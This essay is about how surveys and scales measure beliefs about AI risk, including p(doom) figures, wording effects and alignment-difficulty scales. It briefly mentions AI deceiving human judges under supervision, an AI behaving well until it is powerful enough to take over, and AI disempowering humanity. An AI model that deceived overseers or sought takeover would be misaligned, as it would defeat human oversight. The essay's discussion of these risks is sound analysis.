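Election surveys have dealt with a related problem for decades. They ask voters to place themselves and several politicians on a numbered scale, for example from very liberal to very conservative, and voters use the numbers differently. Aldrich and McKelvey (1977), in *A Method of Scaling with Applications to the 1968 and 1972 Presidential Elections*, proposed a way to separate a voter's use of the numbers from the politicians' positions. Their model can be written as

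*x* = *α* + *βz* + *e*

Here *x* is where a respondent places a politician, and *z* is the politician's position, which the model assumes is the same for everyone. The shift *α* moves all of one respondent's placements up or down, and the stretch *β* spreads them out or squeezes them together. The error *e* is random. Once the model has estimated a respondent's shift and stretch, it can convert that person's self-placement to the shared scale by using it as *x* in (*x* − *α*) / *β*.

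In this invented example, Ines and Tom each place three AI figures and themselves on a scale of worry from 0 to 10.

| | Shared position | Ines's answer | Tom's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Bengio | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Yudkowsky | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Self | to be worked out | 6 | 6 |

Ines and Tom both put themselves at 6, but their positions on the shared scale differ. Ines has a shift of 4 and a stretch of 0.4, so her position is (6 − 4) / 0.4 = 5. Tom has a shift of 0 and a stretch of 0.8, so his is 6 / 0.8 = 7.5. The table shows the same difference without the algebra, since Ines put herself level with Bengio and Tom put himself halfway between Bengio and Yudkowsky.

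In a real survey nobody knows the shared positions beforehand, so the method estimates them together with each respondent's shift and stretch, choosing the values that minimize the total squared error across all respondents. A respondent's stretch can come out negative, which means they have the scale backwards. That could easily happen to someone who mixes up LeCun with Hinton.

The method only works if respondents place at least three figures. With two, some shift and stretch will fit any pair of answers perfectly, leaving no error from which to judge whether respondents agree about the figures. The usual question names only two people and fixes them at opposite ends of the scale, so respondents place neither. Applying the correction would mean turning a casual question into a short questionnaire.

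Hare, Armstrong and colleagues (2015) updated the method in *Using Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling to Study Citizens' Ideological Preferences and Perceptions*. The original version needed each respondent to place every politician and assumed that people were equally accurate about all of them. The Bayesian version calculates a range of plausible values for each unknown. It can handle skipped questions and allows for larger errors about obscure politicians. Applying it to American surveys from 2004 to 2012, they found that voters' uncorrected answers made the electorate look less polarised than it was. Surveys about AI could also understate polarisation if very worried and very unworried people both tend to think of their own views as moderate.

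Neither version fixes the problem with LeCun's timelines, because the model treats misperceptions as random errors around a position that everyone shares. That assumption fails if readers of a profile think LeCun expects AGI in fifty years or more and people who watched the debate think he expects it within twenty, since the two groups have different positions in mind. The model also places every figure on a single line, so it can't recover the separate beliefs that the line has merged.

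The meaning of the scale can also change. Hopkins and Noel (2022), in *Trump and the Shifting Meaning of "Conservative"*, asked party activists which politician in a pair was more liberal or more conservative. They combined the answers into a ranking and compared it with the politicians' voting records. Republicans who had criticised Donald Trump were ranked as less conservative than their votes in Congress would suggest. Activists seem to have been judging loyalty to Trump as well as policy, so a senator who criticised him could be seen as more moderate without voting any differently. The AI scale would have the same problem if people began to place each other on it by their side in a single dispute. For example, if a proposed ban on superintelligence dominated the news, people who supported the ban might be placed close to Yudkowsky even if they thought catastrophe was unlikely.

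### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers can anchor a scale without famous people by using anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people. Each respondent rates themselves and the invented people on the same scale. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. Their main example was a question about how much say people have in getting their government to address issues that interest them.

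Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did. This was hard to believe, because Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for about seventy years, and Chinese citizens had no such power. The researchers had also asked everyone to rate several invented people who lacked clean drinking water. The man with the least influence could not vote, felt that nobody in government cared, and suffered in silence. More than 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When the researchers compared respondents' self-ratings with their ratings of the invented people, Mexico ranked above China.

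The simplest version of the correction uses only rankings. With one vignette, a respondent can be below it, level with it or above it. Two vignettes give five possible positions, and *J* vignettes give 2*J* + 1, as long as the respondent ranks the vignettes in the expected order. Respondents can then mean different things by "a lot of say", because the correction uses only whether they rate themselves above, level with or below the same described person.

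The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that respondents use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the vignettes. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of the same thing. Bago d'Uva and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, tested both among older people in England, using their ratings of vignettes and of their own memory and mobility, along with more objective measures. Both assumptions failed, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning. Van Soest and colleagues (2011) got a more encouraging result when they compared Irish students' ratings of their own drinking with the number of drinks the students reported. So vignettes probably help with some topics and not others, and they would need to be tested for AI.

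A vignette about alignment difficulty might read: "Maria thinks that companies can make advanced AI safe with ordinary testing, as they do with aircraft." Respondents would not need an opinion of Maria, and her stated views would not change over time. Vignette equivalence would be the harder condition to meet, because "advanced AI" could mean a better chatbot to one person and a superintelligence to another. Each belief would also need its own set of vignettes, because a single vignette that gave Maria's timelines, takeoff speed and policy views would merge those beliefs, as a famous name does.

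### Scales marked by descriptions

AI researchers have made scales that don't use people as marks. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a graph of how hard alignment might be, using familiar projects to mark levels of difficulty. It runs from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. People can spread their probability along the graph instead of choosing one point.

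*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) shows this in practice. Hubinger thinks alignment is at the steam-engine end of the difficulty range if it only requires training away bad behaviour that people can easily detect. He considers Apollo-level difficulty very possible and is somewhat sceptical that the problem is as hard as P versus NP. He takes the harder levels seriously because current models are still simple enough for people to check directly. He thinks the real test will come with systems whose work people can't check, or with training that rewards an AI for pursuing goals in the world over long periods. A reader learns much more from this reasoning than from hearing that he is a bit closer to Yudkowsky than to LeCun, and can disagree with a particular step in it.

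Familiar projects aren't perfectly stable marks, though. Respondents have to know how hard the Apollo programme was, and they may judge that by its cost, its duration or its chance of failure. The mathematical mark could also move, because AI systems have recently been producing mathematical results by the hundred. "As hard as P versus NP" may soon suggest a different amount of effort than it did when Olah drew the graph.

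*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, a 2023 essay, uses techniques instead of people to mark its scale. Each level is defined by what would be enough to align transformative AI, and later levels build on earlier ones.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | nothing special, because AI is aligned by default |
| 2 | training on human feedback |
| 3 | adding feedback from AI that follows written principles |
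| 4 | using AI to help people supervise work they can't check unaided |
| 5 | also using AI to research better supervision |
| 6 | also inspecting the AI's internal workings for signs of deception |
| 7 | experiments on dangerous but contained systems |
| 8 | a theory, worked out in advance, of how AI generalises from its training |
| 9 | abandoning deep learning for a new kind of AI |
| 10 | nothing, because alignment is impossible |

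A person used as a mark may change their mind or object to their placement. Level 4 avoids these problems, and few people have strong feelings about it. If one researcher chooses level 3 and another chooses level 7, they can also see that they disagree about whether good behaviour under supervision is adequate evidence of safety. The essay assumes it stops being adequate after level 3, because an AI that earns perfect scores from human judges has probably learned to deceive them.

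The levels only give an order, and the gaps between them are unequal. The essay's guess is that the jumps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are big. Averaging levels is therefore misleading. Someone who gives level 3 and level 9 a 50% chance each has an average of 6, but may think level 6 is impossible. They also face a quite different practical problem from someone who is sure of level 6. According to the essay, a strategy that is necessary if alignment is easy can be catastrophic if it is hard, because weak techniques make a dangerous system look safe.

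Two people with the same beliefs could choose different levels if they disagree about what counts as aligning an AI. One might require a technique that keeps working however intelligent the AI becomes. Another might accept a technique that works on an AI just capable enough to take over alignment research, as the essay says Jan Leike and others do. If human feedback works up to that point and then fails, the second person could choose level 2, while the first would have to choose a much higher level.

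From level 8 up, the essay also assumes a particular kind of takeoff, a "sharp left turn" in which AI suddenly becomes so much more capable that earlier alignment methods stop working. It distinguishes this from very fast but continuous progress, during which AI systems could still supervise slightly stronger ones. Someone who thinks deep learning can never be aligned, but expects its abilities to grow steadily, agrees with the description of level 9 but not with the takeoff assumption behind it.

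Both scales cover only one of the four beliefs. The ten levels are explicitly about technical alignment and leave out how hard it is to survive advanced AI overall. Even at level 1, people could misuse an obedient AI. The scale also omits timelines, though it matters greatly whether researchers have two years or thirty to reach level 6. It shows which technique would be enough, but tractability also depends on whether extra money or time would produce that technique and whether companies would use it. Hubinger says people could fail even in the steam-engine world.

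### What a name can do

Supporters of person-anchored scales could reply that descriptions this careful are long, while the name of a well-documented person can stand for a whole worldview. Yudkowsky has published his reasons at length, so "I agree with Yudkowsky" can convey both his beliefs and how they fit together. A name is especially useful when many of the person's beliefs follow from one.

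John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has tried to find such beliefs. He compares two people's views to two computer programs that are identical except for one setting, which is 5 in the first and 0.3 in the second. That small difference can change many of the results. He calls it a delta, meaning one or a few local differences in belief that account for most of a larger disagreement once their consequences are worked through.

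*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024) traces the two men's disagreement to natural abstraction, the hypothesis that a powerful AI's internal concepts will mostly be ones that human concepts can be translated into. Wentworth thinks the hypothesis is probably true, and he thinks Yudkowsky basically rejects it. If it is false, an AI could not reliably follow instructions, because it could not faithfully represent what the words mean. If it tried to protect humans, it would protect its own alien idea of "humans", which might not include any actual humans. Wentworth says he would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable if the hypothesis were false, and he gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being basically right.

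This is far more informative than placing Wentworth some distance below Yudkowsky on a line, because it identifies the belief and follows its consequences. It also gave Yudkowsky something specific to correct. He replied that he expected an AI to share some human concepts, such as electrons, but to differ more on concepts that depend on a mind's own workings, including human values. He guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at any goal its builders choose. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed there, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do that either.

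Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* starts from the belief that checking whether a solution is good is generally easy. If so, people could safely hand alignment research to AI and check the results. Buyers would also notice bad products and software, leaving fewer large improvements for AI to find, so takeoff would be smoother. Wentworth thinks checking is often hard. He says most of the goods in his house probably have flaws he never noticed but would have paid to avoid. This one belief about checking therefore changes his view of both alignment and takeoff speed.

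Several commenters thought Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano's view. One said the description was not accurate at all. Another replied that the relevant claim is that checking a solution is *easier* than producing one, which can be true even when checking is hard. A third said Christiano is decent at hiring because he recognises how hard it is to verify whether someone is good at their job. Christiano did not reply. Wentworth had given the view he attributed to Christiano almost no chance of being right, so if the commenters were correct, he had confidently rejected a position that Christiano didn't hold.

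Even so, readers could find the mistake because Wentworth had written down what he thought Christiano believed. The dinner guest could also spell out his view by saying, "I agree with what Christiano said in 2019, except that I expect AGI within five years." Even if the other guests had never heard of the interview, they would know his timeline and could ask what he thinks Christiano said.

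## Whether a single probability does better

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made international news with his p(doom). He publicly put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and had accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger said Coxon was right that AI's builders feared it could wipe out humanity, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low, and that a former UK Treasury minister responded by calling for an international treaty.

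Other people objected to the number itself. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argued that a percentage from someone with Hubinger's job title implies expertise and evidence that nobody has. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists could work from earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold did not object to warning people, only to attaching a made-up probability. Shendruk called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that even Hinton, who gives such estimates himself, told CNN that people who do so are "really just making a wild guess".

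The best reply is in the blogger Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), which predates the dispute. It compares a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose two outcomes someone has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The probability of heads is 50% in each case, although a person knows a great deal about the first and almost nothing about the third. A probability describes the balance between outcomes, and a listener who wants to know how much evidence is behind it can ask. Without numbers, people have only words like "very unlikely", which could describe both a crewed trip to Pluto by 2050 and one to the Andromeda galaxy.

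Alexander also points out that good forecasters are well calibrated, so the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. This helps Hubinger less, because forecasters demonstrate their calibration on elections and other events they can check afterwards. Alexander accepts that people should hold their probabilities about AI more lightly, but thinks a probability is still the clearest way to state a lightly held opinion.

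Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, agrees with Alexander about what such numbers mean to the people who use them, but thinks the public understands them differently because most probabilities people encounter, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving an operation, come from a well-understood procedure. A client would be angry to learn that a financial adviser had guessed the 0.05% chance of a portfolio going bust. Valentine suggests first saying that no good models exist and that researchers disagree about basic assumptions, but concedes that people usually drop this caveat when they quote the number. Maxwell's headline, for example, dropped both "personally" and "more than".

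Gold's objection is a good reason not to treat Hubinger's figure as a measurement, but a weaker reason for Hubinger to have left it out. If he had written "a small but serious chance" instead, readers could not have told whether he meant 1% or 30%.

### What a number adds

Percentages share a common unit, so someone who has never heard of LeCun or Yudkowsky can still see that 50% is higher than 10%, and disliking either man can't directly change the answer. People can also compare their estimate of the danger from AI with their estimates for other dangers, or with their own earlier ones, as long as the question stays the same.

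Forecasters can also score a probability against what happens, at least in principle, which they can't do with an answer like "two-thirds of the way to Yudkowsky". A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and the lower score is better. People get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

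Scoring forecasts doesn't work for extinction, because anyone alive to calculate the scores will find that the lowest forecast scored best. Harford makes a similar point about the psychologist Philip Tetlock's method, which is to define an event precisely, set a deadline and wait. Survival is also weak evidence about the size of the risk. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the true risk over a decade is 10% or 1%. If humanity survives the decade, the probability they give to the 10% figure falls only from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%.

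One way around this is to forecast smaller disasters too. Tetlock is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI causes losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the deaths of 10% of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens. According to Harford, the AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Accuracy about small disasters would be some reason to trust these figures, but perhaps not a strong one, because an AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over might cause few small disasters beforehand.

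Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for tests of AI's ability to do AI research were mostly accurate. That is a reason to take their timelines seriously, but it is little evidence of whether they are right about alignment.

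### What the number leaves out

Scribner notes that some people who give a p(doom) mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world's people but allows recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. By these definitions, a permanent worldwide dictatorship would be existential even if it killed nobody, while a plague that killed a billion people would be catastrophic but not existential if civilisation recovered.

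Hubinger was unusually clear about the outcome and the deadline, but Shendruk still changed the deadline when she reported his figure. His decade ends in 2036, whereas she described the figure as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. She may have combined his post with Coxon's, which said AI's builders believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". If the risk were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would be about 4% over four.

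Maxwell's article describes the 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards", a condition that isn't in the post it quotes. Even without a stated condition, a p(doom) depends on how much effort the speaker expects people to make, as LeCun's view did in the Munk debate. Of two people who say 10%, the one who expects strict regulation is more worried than the one who expects none.

### Two people who both say 20%

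You also can't tell from a number which beliefs produced it, even when the outcome and deadline are clear. Two invented forecasters, Leila and Jonas, both give a 20% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2060. Both think extinction would come soon after AGI if it came at all. Leila is 99% sure that AGI will arrive by 2035, but she thinks alignment is mostly solvable, so she puts the chance of extinction if AGI arrives at 20%. Jonas gives AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2060, but he thinks alignment is so hard that extinction would then be 80% likely.

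| Deadline | Leila | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 0.99 × 0.20 ≈ 20% | 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% |
| 2060 | 0.99 × 0.20 ≈ 20% | 0.25 × 0.80 = 20% |
| none | 0.99 × 0.20 ≈ 20% | 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% |

Leila and Jonas agree only because the deadline in the question was 2060. With a deadline of 2040, Leila's probability is five times Jonas's, and with no deadline, his is almost four times hers.

They would also react differently to the same news. If a company built AGI next year, Leila's estimate would hardly change, but Jonas's would jump from 20% to 80%. A treaty that delayed AGI by twenty years would cut Jonas's estimate for 2060 to 4%. Leila's would stay at 20% unless she thought researchers would use the extra time to make alignment more reliable.

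Harford tells a story about a similar mistake at a mainframe computer maker. Its planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but didn't think seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Even with a perfect forecast of the total, the company would not have known what to build.

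### How wording changes researchers' answers

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each respondent saw only one of three questions about extinction. For a separate question, respondents had to assume that human-level AI would exist and divide 100% among possible outcomes for humanity.

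| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because humans are unable to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human-level AI has an "extremely bad" long-run impact, such as extinction | 5% | 9% |

The median in the second row is twice the median in the first, but it should be no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. The difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

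The last row is also odd because its mean was less than half of the second row's. It should have been higher, since "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and respondents could assume that human-level AI would arrive. People may give a bad outcome less probability when they have to divide 100% between bad and good outcomes. Adding a 100-year deadline made a difference small enough to be chance.

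Wording changed researchers' timelines much more. One group estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, though the two dates should be close because occupations are made up of tasks.

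Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap of nearly seventy years. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines. Answers also depended on the question's format. They implied a 50% chance of machines doing every task after 34 years when people gave probabilities for certain years, but after 17 years when people gave the years in which certain probabilities would be reached.

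Effects this large matter for any p(doom) with a deadline. The same person might sound like Leila when asked about tasks and like Jonas when asked about occupations.

AI Impacts ran its newest survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The 2023 forecasts are already badly dated. Respondents expected AI to need about 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, but by late 2026 AI systems were producing hundreds of new results. The gap between the forecasts for tasks and those for occupations may persist even as the forecasts themselves go out of date, since it was more than sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

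### Too little research, or AI that disobeys

Some changes in wording lead to different answers for good reasons. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) reports the answers to two questions that Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent in May 2021 to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, 44 of whom replied. The first question was how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did not do enough technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%, with a mean of about 30%. The second was how likely the same loss was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30%, with a mean of about 40%.

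The first question is largely about how much research could reduce the risk. Bensinger asked people to compare the actual future with one in which humanity made a huge research effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years before AGI arrived. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is very likely and that even this much research would not prevent it should give a low answer to the first question and a high answer to the second. One respondent gave 20% and 90%, explaining that enough technical research was necessary but not sufficient. Another, who gave 26% and 66%, worried that researchers might solve alignment but the company building the AI might apply the solution badly or not at all.

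Other comments show that a respondent with the same beliefs could give different answers depending on how they read the question. One person answered 50% to the second question but said that the most plausible narrow reading would give about 15%. Another answered 15% to the first question, taking it to mean that researchers would hand a blueprint to whoever built AGI, but would have answered about 30% if the question meant that the researchers would build the AGI themselves.

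### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, found a far larger effect in a 2023 study. When respondents estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they gave it as "1 in X" and saw the odds of some unlikely events for reference, the median was about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues report that college graduates' answers about existential risk from AI also differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction corresponds to 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance to about 530.

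The second format changed two things at once, so the test can't show whether the odds or the reference events had more effect. Both could matter. People rarely think of percentages below 1%, so someone who considers extinction extremely unlikely may still write 1% or 5%. Reference events make tiny probabilities easier to express, but they may also suggest that a tiny answer is expected, so neither format is clearly right. Grace and colleagues think quantitative training might make AI researchers less susceptible to these effects. They also doubt that more examples would radically lower the researchers' answers, because those who have thought most about AI risk tend to give higher numbers.

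A report can also misstate what people meant by a number. In 2025, FRI asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which FRI's report first presented as the probability of that scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, pointed out the mistake, and FRI corrected the wording. An expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario and still be certain that those colleagues would be wrong.

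### How much of the spread is real disagreement

People disagree widely even when they answer the same question. In Bensinger's survey, one respondent answered about 2% to both questions and another answered 98% and 96%. Shendruk reports that in an FRI forecasting tournament with 169 participants, estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group.

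A rough calculation from the AI Impacts survey's published means and standard deviations implies that the choice among its three extinction questions accounts for only about 0.6% of the variance in the answers. The rest is variation among people who answered the same question. Some of that comes from careless answers and from people interpreting the words differently, as Bensinger's respondents did, but much of it is probably real disagreement.

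Differences of interpretation could still explain much of the spread in public figures' estimates, since each chooses their own definition of doom. The respondent who moved from 50% to 15% changed the odds by a factor of almost six, the largest such change in the comments Bensinger quotes. The same factor separates 10% from about 39%, so two public figures who say 10% and 40% might hold the same beliefs but define doom differently. Reconciling Hubinger's 10% with Yudkowsky's 95% would take a far bigger difference in definition.

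Some of the real disagreement may come from what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who were least familiar with safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them.

Comparisons between different groups are harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that put an adapted version of the first AI Impacts extinction question to an audience at Harvard. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. The organisers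 had also added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses, which may have led people to assume that nobody would slow AI down. The results don't show how much each difference contributed.

Question format matters most for very low estimates. If one person says 1% and another says one in a million, the FRI test suggests that the whole difference could come from how they were asked. LeCun gives his p(doom) by calling AI doom less likely than an asteroid strike or a nuclear holocaust. FRI's respondents gave tiny answers in a similar format, so LeCun may be closer to a researcher who writes "1%" on a survey than their two answers suggest.

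## Asking about each belief separately, and how far the answers move together

Leila and Jonas both gave a 20% chance of extinction by 2060, but asking when they expected AGI would have revealed a difference between them. Several short questionnaires ask about each belief separately, so someone who expects AGI soon and thinks alignment is easy can report both beliefs. The extra questions are most useful if the answers vary independently.

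### AI Views Snapshots

Rob Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) plotted each respondent as a point, with one risk question on each axis. In 2023 he published a longer questionnaire, AI Views Snapshots. He thought discussions of AI on Twitter had turned into arguments about whether someone was a doomer, an accelerationist or a techno-optimist, and he wanted people to exchange specific claims and probabilities instead.

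His chart lists about a dozen statements. People mark how likely they think each one is, and which other answers a reasonable, informed person could give. Many are about "STEM+ AI", meaning AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table groups shortened versions of the statements by the belief they mainly concern.

| Belief | Statements |
|---|---|
| Timelines | STEM+ AI is physically impossible; it will exist by 2035; it will exist by 2100 |
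| Takeoff speed | within 10 years of STEM+ AI, AIs will be *able* to disempower humanity |
| Alignment difficulty | with enough knowledge, people could build vastly superhuman AI that reliably does good; researchers will solve enough of the alignment problem in time |
| Tractability | technical research is more useful than policy work for preventing AI catastrophes; governments will generally handle AI risk reasonably |
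| Several beliefs at once | within 10 years of STEM+ AI, AIs *will* disempower humanity; the first STEM+ AI will disempower humanity within three months |
| Values | if AI replaced humanity, the future would go about as well or better; never building STEM+ AI would be a huge tragedy |

The two ten-year statements are useful together. Someone who expects very powerful but obedient AI can give 90% to "able" and 5% to "will", which a p(doom) would have hidden. The three-month statement has no such partner. A commenter noticed that it asks about two things, whether takeoff is fast and whether the AI is unaligned. In symbols, the answer is

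P(disempowerment within three months) = P(*F*) × P(*D* | *F*)

where *F* means that AI becomes able to disempower humanity within three months, and *D* means that it does so in that time. A person who gives *F* a 50% chance and *D* a 4% chance if *F* happens will answer 2%. So will a person who gives *F* 4% and *D* 50%. The person who thinks *F* is likely has to rely on alignment being solved before the first STEM+ AI exists, while the other expects time to fix problems afterwards.

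One respondent said the three-month statement's probability was almost certainly below 1%, both because they thought society can't change that fast and because they thought alignment is very easy. Either reason would have been enough, so readers who saw only the number couldn't have known that the respondent held both views. The commenter who noticed the problem suggested asking for the chance of a fast takeoff on its own, or the chance of one if the AI is unaligned. They also asked whether an aligned AI that took over and created a good world would count as disempowering humanity.

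The chart measures tractability less well than timelines. Someone who thinks research and policy would both help enormously could give 50% to the statement comparing them, as could someone who thinks both are useless. Bensinger strongly favoured policy work, and a commenter asked whether that was because too little time remained for research or because he expected research to fail anyway. Another commenter said that people who aren't worried about AI usually expect far more money and staff to go into safety before AGI arrives, and proposed a statement about whether the number of full-time technical safety researchers would grow tenfold by 2030. Answers would show how much effort people expect, which is the *e* in *R*(*e*), but not how much they think that effort would lower the risk.

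Even a plain question about dates can be ambiguous. Audrey Tang, then a minister in Taiwan's government, gave STEM+ AI a 99% chance of existing by 2035 but only a 1% chance of existing by 2100. Tang expected human scientists to improve so much in between that AI would no longer outperform the best of them. The two answers are consistent because Bensinger's definition compares AI with human scientists, and the definition has no fixed year for that comparison.

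The chart still helped Tang and another user find their main disagreement. After seeing Tang's answers, the user asked why Tang was so confident that researchers would solve alignment in time and that governments would be reasonable. Tang replied that policymakers and AI companies were already coordinating more, and that people respond quickly once they see a specific harm to society. The user agreed that awareness of the danger was growing but expected AGI to arrive too soon for that to be enough.

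### Dahlgren's five questions

Dahlgren wanted something shorter, with questions "you could answer at a cocktail party". She proposes five:

1. In what year will transformative AI arrive?
2. If governments add no further regulation, how likely is it that AI gradually disempowers humanity before 2050?
3. Do the main risks come from bad actors who use AI to build destructive technologies and concentrate power, or from AI systems that try to eliminate humanity?
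4. How heavily should governments regulate future AI?
5. Should all leading AI companies have to open-source their models, so that everyone has equal access to the most powerful ones?

She would convert each answer to a number from −1 to 1 and plot the first three on the axes of a three-dimensional graph. Her second question is clearly better than an ordinary p(doom) because it specifies the outcome, the deadline and the amount of regulation. If two people answer it differently, the reason can't be that they expect different amounts of new regulation.

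Her questions don't cover all four beliefs, though. They leave out takeoff speed and address alignment difficulty only indirectly, through the risk of disempowerment and the choice between bad actors and hostile AI. Turning that choice into a scale from −1 to 1 creates a new problem, because someone who thinks both dangers are severe belongs at 0 along with someone who thinks both are negligible.

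The regulation question measures what people want, not what they think would work. A libertarian might believe strict rules would greatly reduce the risk and still oppose them. Dahlgren suggests a variation closer to tractability, which asks for the smallest intervention that would prevent gradual disempowerment.

### Combined questions and single questions

Survey textbooks have long warned against double-barrelled questions, such as "Are you satisfied with your pay and working conditions?" An employee who likes the conditions but not the pay has no accurate answer. A "yes" suggests satisfaction with both, but a "no" could mean dissatisfaction with either or both. Bassili and Scott (1996), in *Response Latency as a Signal to Question Problems in Survey Research*, timed people's answers and found that several kinds of badly written question, including double-barrelled ones, took longer to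 answer. Slow answers suggest that people notice the difficulty, but they don't show how people resolve it, for example by answering only the part they care about or by trying to average the two.

Splitting a question removes that ambiguity, but a single question about one belief can still be a poor measure of it. People misread words, pick a number hastily or feel differently the next day. Asking several questions about the same belief and averaging the answers cancels some of this noise. If any two of the questions have a correlation of *r*, the reliability of the average of *n* questions is

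*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. With *r* = 0.5, one question has a reliability of 0.5, two together have 0.67 and four together have 0.8. These figures come from the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists have used since 1910.

The effect can be large enough to change what researchers conclude about the public. Earlier research had found that most Americans have unstable opinions about political issues. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, found that much of this apparent instability came from relying on single questions. When they averaged many questions about the same broad issue, opinions became much more stable over time, and with enough questions they approached the stability of party identification.

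In *The Predictive Validity of Multiple-Item Versus Single-Item Measures of the Same Constructs*, Bergkvist and Rossiter (2007) found that one question about liking an advertisement or a brand predicted other answers as well as several questions did. They recommended single questions for things that people understand easily and in the same way. Diamantopoulos and colleagues (2012) later found that several questions predicted better under most conditions.

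One question may be enough to find out when someone expects AI to reach a given threshold, if the question defines that threshold carefully. Finding out how difficult they think alignment is probably takes several questions, since people can disagree about what counts as alignment, which systems it has to work on and how reliable it has to be.

Noise in the answers also makes beliefs look less connected than they are. The correlation between two sets of answers is roughly the correlation between the underlying beliefs multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If each question has a reliability of 0.6, two beliefs with a true correlation of 0.5 will produce answers with a correlation of about 0.3. A weak correlation between two single questions is therefore weaker evidence for separate dimensions than it appears.

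### Fifty-nine safety leaders

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, surveyed people who were about to attend. They published results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, whether or not employers had adopted it.

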